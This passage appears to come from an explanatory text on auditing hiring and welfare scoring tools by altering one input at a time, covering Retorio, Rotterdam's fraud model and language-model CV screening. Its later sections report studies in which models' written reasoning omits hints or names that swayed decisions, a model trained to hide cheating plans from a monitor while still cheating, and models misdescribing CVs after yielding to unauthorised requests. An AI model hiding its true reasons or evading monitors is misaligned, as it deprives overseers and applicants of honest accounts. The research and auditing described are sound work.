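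1. Submit a case and record its score.
2. Submit the identical case again. If the score moves, the movement is noise.
3. Change one feature of the case, hold everything else fixed, and submit the altered version.
4. Do this for many cases and average the differences.

For n cases,

average effect = (1 / n) × sum of [score with the feature changed − score of the original]

The auditor calculates the same average for the unchanged resubmissions, which shows how large an effect noise alone can produce. In an invented example, a tool scores interview videos from 0 to 100, and she edits the videos of five candidates to add glasses.

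| Candidate | First score | Same video again | With glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 57 | 58 |
| B | 55 | 58 | 52 |
| C | 71 | 65 | 69 |
| D | 48 | 50 | 49 |
| E | 64 | 60 | 62 |
| Average | 60 | 58 | 58 |

The candidates' average score fell by two points with glasses, but it also fell by two points when the same videos without glasses were scored a second time, so this test gives no evidence that glasses matter. Individual scores here change by two to six points even when the video stays the same, and five candidates are too few for those changes to cancel out. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. In this example it is typically about 1.9 points with five candidates and 0.4 with 100, so a real two-point effect would be easy to see in the larger test.

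The average change can also be zero even when an input affects individual scores, as it would be if glasses added ten points for half the candidates and took ten away from the rest. Auditors therefore also check how far individual scores move and whether the candidates stay in the same order.

The same steps can expose a score that doesn't change when it should. The AI Incident Database's *MyInterview* page describes a 2021 test in which two interview tools gave positive results, such as a rating of "competent" in English, to answers spoken in German.

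### Glasses, bookshelves and personality

Retorio, a Munich start-up, sells software that scores job applicants from short videos. It rates them on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The founders told Munich Startup that a short application video is enough to "reliably recognize" important traits.

In 2021, reporters at Bavaria's public broadcaster tested the software with several hundred clips. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes two sets of tests. In one, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, always with the same words and in the same style. In the other, producers edited existing recordings of a more varied group of people, changing one factor at a time. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports these results:

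| Change | Applicant | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Art or a bookshelf in the background | Asian man | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

*Blackbox Reporting* calls some of the differences considerable but gives no numbers. The edited videos are better evidence than the outfit changes because every word and expression stays the same when only the background is edited. The actress couldn't give exactly the same performance twice, so her delivery may explain part of the difference in scores between her outfits. To know how much, the reporters would have needed several takes in one outfit.

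Changes to the sound had little effect. The developers say the software analyses voice and language as well as gestures and facial expressions, so this result raises doubts about whether all of these affect the score. The doubt is more serious if the reporters changed the answers than if they changed only the sound quality, since a good tool's scores should depend on what a candidate says but not on the microphone.

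Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". The reply makes more sense given how the company says it built its model. More than 2,500 people rated strangers in short video clips, and Retorio measures its software by how closely it matches those ratings. The target is therefore the impression that someone makes on strangers, who may well think better of a person with a bookshelf. A score could predict that impression accurately and still be wrong about the person. Putting a picture on the wall doesn't change someone's conscientiousness, which Retorio describes as a matter of responsibility, organisation and goal-setting, or their neuroticism, which it describes as a long-term emotional state.

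Retorio cites research in which other people's ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings did. This supports asking observers, though many of the observers in that research were supervisors, co-workers or customers who had seen the person at work. Retorio also cites studies of short clips, but none of this research explains why the background should affect the score.

Its 90% accuracy figure is also measured against the human assessors' ratings. The software's rating differs from theirs by 10% on average, for example 2.7 instead of 3. Suppose the assessors give five people 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4. A program that answered 3 every time would be off by about 8% on average, so it would be about 92% accurate by this measure despite giving everyone the same personality score.

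Elsewhere, Retorio says that only factors within the applicant's control affect the results. But applicants have limited control over the quality of their webcam, and a woman who wears a headscarf for religious reasons may not regard it as optional. Retorio also says that it tests its models on about 100,000 photographs of faces. Those tests compare average scores between ethnic groups, ages and sexes, so they can't show how the background behind an applicant affects the score.

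It is unclear how much a short video reveals about personality. *AVI-Personality* (2026) notes that earlier collections of such videos often used loosely structured material, which made it hard to tell whether the behaviour reflected real traits. In its own collection, raters scored applicants' answers to both generic questions and questions designed to bring out particular traits, so researchers can compare the two.

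### One candidate, two file formats

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues tested the stability of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality from CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Other audits of hiring tools, including those that New York City's hiring law requires, mostly look for bias. Humantic AI claimed to be 80 to 100% accurate and Crystal 80%, but neither company explained how it had measured this. The researchers collected CVs and profiles from 94 graduate students in New York and spent about $3,000 on subscriptions.

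They borrowed their standard from psychology, where a test has good test-retest reliability if people who take it twice get similar results. The usual measure is a correlation, which is 1 if both rounds put everyone in the same order and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In a standard textbook, the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals is 0.90, and 0.95 is desirable. The table gives each product's lowest and highest correlation across the traits it scores.

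| What differed between the two rounds | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, same CV about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Link to the person's LinkedIn profile added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| CV in one round, LinkedIn profile in the other | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same person's LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

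The first row is the noise check. Both products passed it on this measure, so noise can't explain the low figures further down. Crystal's file-format result also shows that an average can hide large changes in individual scores. Its median scores hardly changed between formats, but two people scored around 30 for "steadiness" with a plain text file and around 60 with a PDF, and the reverse happened for two others.

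The researchers found that a LinkedIn link in a CV mattered so much to Humantic AI because the software imported information from the profile and permanently connected the profile to any email address on the CV. A document containing only that email address then got the same personality score. A CV containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" also changed the score of the linked profile. Because one query could alter the result of the next, the researchers had to remove names and contact details from the CVs before testing anything else.

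Some of the other comparisons changed more than a single feature. People update their LinkedIn profiles, so part of the change in scores over several months could be justified. A CV and a profile also contain different information, but both products let employers rank candidates scored from one against candidates scored from the other, which makes sense only if the two are interchangeable. Humantic AI scored the CVs with and without the link four months apart, although the month-long check makes it unlikely that time alone explains correlations as low as 0.08. The students were also all in technical fields, and similar people are harder to rank consistently. Employers face the same difficulty, since people who apply for the same job tend to be alike.

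Stability is a minimum requirement, and stable scores may still not predict anything about work. For example, a tool that scored people by the length of their surname would pass almost every test in the table. The publisher of DiSC, the personality model that both products use, advises against using it to screen job applicants.

Recent tests have applied the same steps to language models that screen CVs. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) scored identical CVs repeatedly and found that consistency varied dramatically between models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) changes how a CV presents a candidate's skills but not the skills themselves, then counts how often the better-scoring candidate in a pair changes:

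flip rate = comparisons with a different result after the change / all comparisons

It scores each CV separately to keep the order of presentation from affecting the result. This is a sensible precaution, because *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that all four models it tested picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests whether models respond to differences that should matter, by giving one candidate up to three more relevant qualifications than the other. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs, but models generally did worse when the two CVs were more alike.

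### Inside Rotterdam's welfare score

Reporters investigating Rotterdam's welfare fraud score obtained the model itself and could run it on their own computers as often as they liked. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and each year investigated about 1,000 of those ranked highest. Some had to show bank statements, and investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes.

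The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the system after nearly two years of requests, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. The city handed over the source code and eventually the model, but refused on privacy grounds to release the training data. It later released the data by accident, in the code behind a set of charts. The findings appeared on WIRED's website in March 2023, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025).

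The model consisted of 500 small decision trees, added in sequence, and used 315 inputs. These included age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, about 20 measures of language, and case workers' subjective comments, some about a person's appearance.

The welfare fraud model was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, some chosen at random and others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample of recipients. Age was by far the most important input, but the data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative set would have had about 880. The label was also broader than "fraud" suggests, because recipients must report any change in their finances or living situation, and the city was looking for unreported changes.

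Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that find something wrong, and random checks do so 21% of the time, checks chosen by the model would do so about 32% of the time. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the city's figure is right, but about two out of three people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

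To find out what raised the score, Braun and colleagues scored two copies of the training data that differed in one input. To test gender, for example, they made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They counted people as flagged if they scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10% of the original data. They also compared the men and women in the original data, and the two methods often gave different answers.

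Parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7 in the original data. When the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor for parents with one child was 1.09, so most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common, such as past relationships. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed only gender, the gap grew to almost 0.02, because other differences between men and women had partly hidden the effect of gender.

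Age and Dutch proficiency mattered more. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the reporters changed all the proficiency measures together, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

The reporters never received the labels, so they couldn't check whether young people or people who spoke Dutch poorly broke the rules more often. For language, that question may matter less legally, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination to select people as high-risk based on their language.

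The city accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It also agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have poor literacy too. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that external auditors had also criticised the system because people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The code included a script that checked whether some groups were flagged too often, but the city had never run it, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

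Much simpler tools can have similar faults. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet and a short script to score benefit recipients for fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters reconstructed the calculations and found the scores "random and prejudiced".

### Amsterdam tries to build a fairer model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a tool that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. In *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, Mark describes it as an "explainable boosting machine" with 15 non-sensitive inputs. It is the same kind of readable additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. When tests showed bias, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

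Amsterdam tried the revised system on live applications and found that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women, and that the city scrapped the tool. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives September 2023 as the end date. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published their investigation in 2025, after the city released several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

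Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the system and stopping when it failed. The failure also shows a limit of controlled input change. If gender was not among the 15 inputs, changing a woman's gender on her application could not have changed her score, so the test would have found no effect even though the system was biased against women.

### When altered cases mislead

The Amsterdam problem arises whenever other inputs also reveal the trait that the auditor changes. In Rotterdam, records of meetings with the municipality revealed whether someone had met the language requirement, and case workers tended to expect people who hadn't met it to take longer to find a job. An auditor who changed only the test result would have left the meeting records and the case workers' expectations unchanged, and so underestimated the effect of language. Comparing real groups includes these indirect effects,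 but also the effects of every other difference between the groups. An auditor needs both methods, because changing one input shows whether the tool uses the trait directly, while comparing groups shows whether people with the trait fare worse.

Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, go further and argue that gender and race are broader systems of power, so nobody can isolate and remove them as attributes. They direct the argument at vendors who say they have stripped gender and race from their tools, but it also applies to an auditor who believes she has changed a person's gender by editing one field. A narrower finding, such as that adding a headscarf changes a score, would still hold because it doesn't depend on any view of what gender or race is.

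An altered case can also describe somebody who could not exist. If an auditor changes a childless claimant into a parent but leaves the number of children at zero, the model scores a combination absent from its training data, and the result means little. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 such links between Rotterdam's variables and changed the linked ones together. They concede that some odd cases may remain, such as people over 60 with a young child. They repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones and mostly got similar results. Using artificial records guards against relying too heavily on the training data, but altering them can produce impossible people just as easily.

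Features can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on another. An auditor can measure this by changing each feature alone and then both together:

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

In Rotterdam, being a woman added 0.022 to the average score for people without children and 0.018 for people with children, an interaction of only −0.004. But 315 inputs form 49,455 pairs, and nobody could test every larger combination. The reporters instead built a few profiles from traits they already knew raised the score and from people they had met. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. That figure compares two extremes, so it gives little information about the gap between typical claimants.

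Before changing an input, the auditor has to decide whether the change should affect the score. This is easy to decide for file format but harder for wording. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that clear communication may be one of the skills an interview is meant to assess, so rewriting an answer can change the evidence as well as the style.

What an audit can show also depends on the number of queries. As with the postcode in the rental example, one altered case can refute a claim that a feature plays no part, but it can't show how much the feature matters for most applicants. Testing many features on a noisy tool can produce false findings. If each test has a 5% risk of error, about 16 of 315 features would seem to matter even if none did. An auditor can correct for this, as Rhea and colleagues did, by dividing the accepted risk by the number of tests.

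With a very large number of cases, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the auditor also has to check whether it changes what happens to people. Even a small shift can push many people over a cut-off if they were already close to it. Rotterdam's gender gap was at most 0.02, yet women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

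## Language models that give reasons for their decisions

The rental leaflet gives every applicant the same description of the tool. Suppose the letting agency replaces the software with a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The agency gives it each application and the letting rules, and asks for a decision with reasons. The woman now gets a paragraph about her own application, which gives a seven-month gap in her employment as the reason the model declined her. Each decision comes with its own stated mechanism, so an auditor has one to test for every applicant.

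*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) names LinkedIn and Indeed among the platforms that already use language models in hiring.

The explanation the woman received would be wrong if there was no gap, or if the agency's rules don't treat a gap as grounds for refusal. An auditor can find either mistake by reading the application and the rules. It is harder to detect a problem when the explanation is accurate and follows the rules, but the model actually rejected her because of her surname. That explanation is plausible but not faithful, like an attribution map that traces a bird's outline whatever the network has learned. Reading it more carefully won't help, because a model that rejected her because of the gap could have written the same thing.

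An explanation written after the decision can't have affected it. Many tools instead have the model reason in writing before it decides. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it can affect the decision because the model processes its own earlier words as it continues. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. But the model can still use the surname in the application without writing about it.

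### Planting a hint

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to add a cue that could sway the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 used cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

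Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

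| Hint | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden-looking tags contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

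The overall rate was 69.7%, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not do consistently better.

As with the sepsis model, these rates depend heavily on how the researcher defines and measures them, so a single percentage means little without its definition. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young scored the same responses with a method that first searches for telltale words such as "professor", the figure rose to 94.8%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59% with another version of the test. Their comparison between models is more useful because both took the same test, and DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the cue only 7% of the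 time.

Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the study did not measure how often answers change by chance. A model that changes its answer by chance will sometimes pick the hinted option, and then there is no influence for its reasoning to acknowledge. This probably matters little for the stolen answer key, which changed 54% of answers. It could explain part of the low acknowledgment rate for the "previous conversation" hint, which changed 11%, although Young used settings meant to make the answers repeatable.

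Applicants may also see less than auditors. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave little room for background. Either way, someone who receives only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

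Training can make written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated. They therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. A hiring vendor that trained its model never to mention race could create the same problem, so an auditor should ask whether the vendor rewarded or penalised the model's explanations during training.

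### One CV under two names

A hint in an exam question is an artificial influence on a model's answer. To test an influence that matters in hiring, an auditor can submit the same CV under two names and compare both the decisions and the explanations.

Karvonen and Marks tested language models' hiring decisions on real CVs from information technology, using names that suggested a Black or White man or woman. They instructed the models not to discriminate. In tests without details about the employer, this instruction kept the gaps between groups in the share of candidates selected for interview close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The largest gaps in the study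 were about 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The gaps remained after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's description.

Where models explained their decisions, the researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither check found any mention of race or gender. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, changing the name changed the decision, and none of the explanations acknowledged this.

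If Claude had mentioned the influence in even 5% of such cases, the chance of finding no mention in 63 would be about 4%. That calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the name caused every change in result. Some candidates may have been so close to the cutoff that their result would have changed on a second try anyway, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of that size.

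This is far below the rates in the hint tests. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model needs its written steps to solve a hard problem, but can easily give a plausible justification for either decision when screening CVs. The kind of influence may also matter, because a hint states an answer and a model can describe using it, while a name may only change the outcome of a close decision. Whichever explanation is right, a good result on the hint test is weak evidence that a hiring tool's reasons are faithful.

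Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. In the Meta setting, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason before deciding, then returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), another hiring audit, therefore runs each test with and without requiring a two- or three-sentence explanation. Auditors need to use the employer's prompt, because a tool that looks fair without explanations may behave differently with them.

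Explanations are harder to interpret when the versions of a CV differ in more than the name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the name, title, pronouns and some descriptive words changed. For example, a woman might be described as "empathetic" and a man as "decisive". Five language models, all fairly old or small by the standards of late 2026, estimated a salary for each version, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation.

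Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. To separate the causes, the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same descriptive words. The male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of the four models tested when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as senior experts. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest.

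The recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive, mostly because they repeated words the researchers had put into the CVs. An auditor who compared only the explanations could mistake this repetition for the model's own stereotype. The salary gap is better evidence of unequal treatment, but the recommendations did not reliably reflect the part of the gap that came from the name, title and pronouns.

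The two studies found bias in opposite directions, though they don't strictly contradict each other. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions to interview, Keita and colleagues measured salaries, and the two studies used different models and prompts. An employer can't assume that a result from one hiring task applies to another.

*PopResume* (2026) criticises audits of this kind for measuring gaps between groups without identifying how they arise. It offers instead a set of 60,800 CVs that preserves the relationships between people's characteristics found in the population. Researchers can use it to separate the part of a gap due to differences in qualifications from the part due to stand-ins for race or gender. This addresses a limit of paired tests, which change one name at a time, but researchers can still use those tests to answer the narrower question of whether the name itself made a difference.

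### Checking the reason itself

An auditor can use a model's stated reason for a decision to choose which input to change. If the model rejects a candidate for lacking experience with databases, for example, she can add that experience to the CV and submit it again.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this idea on quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers with short descriptions. One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. A model ruled out a 1921 film because its description did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, not necessarily the true one, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead did not change the model's answer.

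Across 387 questions and three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. Three other models showed no reliable difference, and neither did the original three when they chose among six options instead of four. With six options, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option that the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. An auditor who added the missing fact without also testing an irrelevant sentence in the same option could therefore attribute to the model's stated reason an effect that any extra text would have had.

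In about 32% of the rejections that cited a specific missing fact, the description already included that fact, so the stated reason was false regardless of what caused the decision.

A test like Rastogi's can also miss a faithful reason. A candidate who lacks both database experience and a required licence will still be rejected after the auditor adds the experience, even if the model did take it into account. The auditor would have to add everything listed as missing in the model's explanation, one item at a time and then together.

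In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested whether language models notice qualifications at all. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a CV with only the required qualifications, then made versions with up to three of these removed or up to three preferred ones added, giving 210 CVs in total. Fifteen specialists compared pairs of CVs and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time. Four open models each assessed every CV 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which the result got worse after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

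| Model | Shortlisted less often | Lower average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 100% |

The scores almost always fell, but the decisions often stayed the same. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72 to 59.5 when the CV lacked three requirements, yet the model still shortlisted that CV every time. An employer who asked only for a yes or no would have seen no sign that the requirements were missing.

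The models also marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear, which is the easiest kind of reason to check. All four reliably noticed when a qualification had been added. They were much less reliable at noticing when a required one had been removed, with detection rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A checklist from the weakest model would often mark a qualification as present when it wasn't in the CV.

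The name tests gave a less clear result than the "little or no bias" that the paper's introduction reports for every model. The researchers found no significant difference between Indian surnames associated with protected castes and other surnames. But in a test with names common in the United States, 29 comparisons between groups were significant for Nemotron-3-Ultra and none were for the other three models. For one surgeon's CV, Nemotron gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The researchers also warn in the appendix that finding no significant difference does not show that a model is neutral.

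Finally, the researchers checked whether decisions and reasons still agreed after someone asked for a different result without the authority to do so. The decision changed in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and all 93 had new problems in the justification, such as a claim that the candidate met a requirement she did not meet. Only eight of the 2,098 unchanged decisions had new problems. It is not very surprising that all 93 did, because if the CV doesn't support the new decision, a model can justify it only by misdescribing the CV or by relying on a permission that nobody gave.

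All these checks compare the reasons with the CV, the rules and the decision. The researchers state that their audit "does not establish whether an explanation faithfully represents the model's internal computation". A model could pass every check and still favour certain names, as long as it always cited a true and relevant reason.

### What written reasons are good for

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's written reasoning can be informative for monitoring even if it is incomplete and doesn't perfectly match the model's internal computation. The reasoning only has to be related to the behaviour that a monitor is looking for.

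Reading a model's stated reasons is a good way to find problems that affect many decisions. If a model acknowledges an influence only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, an auditor who reads 20 affected decisions has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement, if the cases are independent. A mention of a forbidden factor is a strong reason to investigate, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the factor had no influence. In the hiring test, it would have misled the auditor completely.

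Written reasons also give applicants something to dispute. If the model rejects a candidate for having no database experience, she can point to the line in her CV that describes it. Glenn Rodríguez, the prisoner who found a mistake in his COMPAS assessment, could not show that it had affected his score. The job applicant is better off because the written reason identifies the fact the model supposedly relied on. But correcting the mistake may not change the decision, so she also needs someone to run the model again on the corrected application and tell her the result.

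### Changing what the model represents

Researchers with access to a model's weights can bypass the written explanation. As a language model processes a CV, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving along it makes the concept stronger or weaker. Karvonen and Marks used this to reduce the influence of race and gender:

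1. Run the model on texts that differ in the trait, such as the race suggested by a name, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result to get the direction for that trait.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model processes a new CV, move its activations to the midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

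For one trait, the edit is

new activations = old activations − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction.

In an invented example, CVs with typically Black names average 3 along the direction for race and those with typically White names average −1, so the midpoint is 1. The edit moves a new CV to 1, whether it started at 2.4 or −0.5, and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged. If the gap in interview rates then shrinks, the model had been using something along that direction.

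The researchers tested the edit on four open models. One of them, Mistral Small, had developed an 11-point racial gap once they added Meta's details. After the edit, gaps were typically under one point and always below 2.5. When there was no bias to remove, the edit changed the models' acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

They also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit, which the researchers had built from names in a different set of texts, greatly reduced this gap too. That is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college, and were not just responding to its prestige or something else about it.

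Finding a trait represented inside a model is much weaker evidence that it affects decisions than altering that representation and seeing the decisions change. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) makes this point about hiring. A model can represent a candidate's gender, perhaps just to choose the right pronoun, without using it in the recommendation. The paper describes a hypothetical tool that would trace a written reason such as "limited leadership potential" back to passages in the CV and to features inside the model. An auditor using it would still have to alter those features to learn whether they had affected the decision.

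Internal tests generalise to some extent. Karvonen and Marks found their directions with short invented scenarios, and the edit worked on real CVs with different employers, instructions and signs of race. But they report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, on two smaller models, removed only about half of the bias and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. A cruder edit, which set the trait to zero instead of moving it to the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Because a broken model can also treat everyone alike, an auditor has to check that an edited model still works.

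Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give broader reasons for caution in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because the two studies used different methods. Lan and colleagues also warn that edits like these may work less well on data unlike the data used to develop them, and recommend testing the edits on varied examples.

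For now, auditors need the vendor's cooperation to test the internals of a commercial hiring tool. Karvonen and Marks edited open models, but the explanations they checked for mentions of race and gender came from GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, whose weights are not public. Their evidence that the explanations left out race and gender therefore comes from different models than their evidence about the internal cause. They also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, mostly without detailed job descriptions.

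### What a confidence value promises

Some decision software gives a number with each decision instead of a reason. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited two "typed decision models", which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. The models were Jev, which customers can use only through the vendor's online service, and Laya, whose weights are public. In the main test, the models read a short user request and chose from five options what the user wanted.

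Jev's vendor, TypeSafe, writes that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", though it adds that this describes groups of answers and does not guarantee any single one. Of the answers that Jev gave with a probability of 1.00, 724 of 728 were correct in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English. The claim is therefore false if read literally, but the results are consistent with Jev's rounding to two decimal places, which turns any probability from 0.995 up into 1.00.

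Companies want confidence scores so that software can decide cases alone when its score is high and pass the rest to a person. If a company promises that at least 95% of the automatic decisions will be right, the obvious method is to take a sample of cases with known answers and choose the lowest confidence cut-off at which 95% of the accepted answers were right. This is unreliable because a sample that just reaches 95% is about as likely to overstate the real accuracy as to understate it. Brom and Weigang found that cut-offs chosen this way failed far too often in 147 of 190 evaluations.

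The promise held in all 190 under a stricter method, Learn then Test. This method accepts a cut-off only if the sample's results would be unlikely if the tool's true accuracy were below the target. It also leaves more cases for people to review. With a 99% target in Portuguese, Jev decided 848 of every 1,000 cases alone under the obvious method and 338 under the stricter one.

A tool's promised accuracy also may not hold for other users. Brom and Weigang set Jev's cut-off so that the answers it accepted would be at least 95% accurate in American English, then tried the same requests in 51 other languages and regional varieties. Accepted answers met that target in eight of them. Accuracy in American English had been 96.2%, so a drop of more than 1.2 percentage points was enough to miss the target.

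High confidence doesn't show that the model has used the input properly, either. The researchers trained Laya further on examples of the task, then submitted blank requests. It still chose the right option 42% of the time, compared with 18% before the extra training and 20% for guessing. It had apparently learned which requests were common. An auditor can easily test almost any tool of this kind with blank cases.

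A model's confidence also does not show which explanations to trust. Brom and Weigang ranked the words in each request by how much removing each one lowered the probability of Laya's answer, then deleted them in that order. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. How quickly it fell was only weakly related to the model's confidence, and the direction of the relationship varied between versions. Two decisions with almost identical confidence also differed greatly in how fragile they were. In one, a single word accounted for nearly all of a probability of 0.997. In the other, with a probability of 0.9999, removing any one word made no difference.

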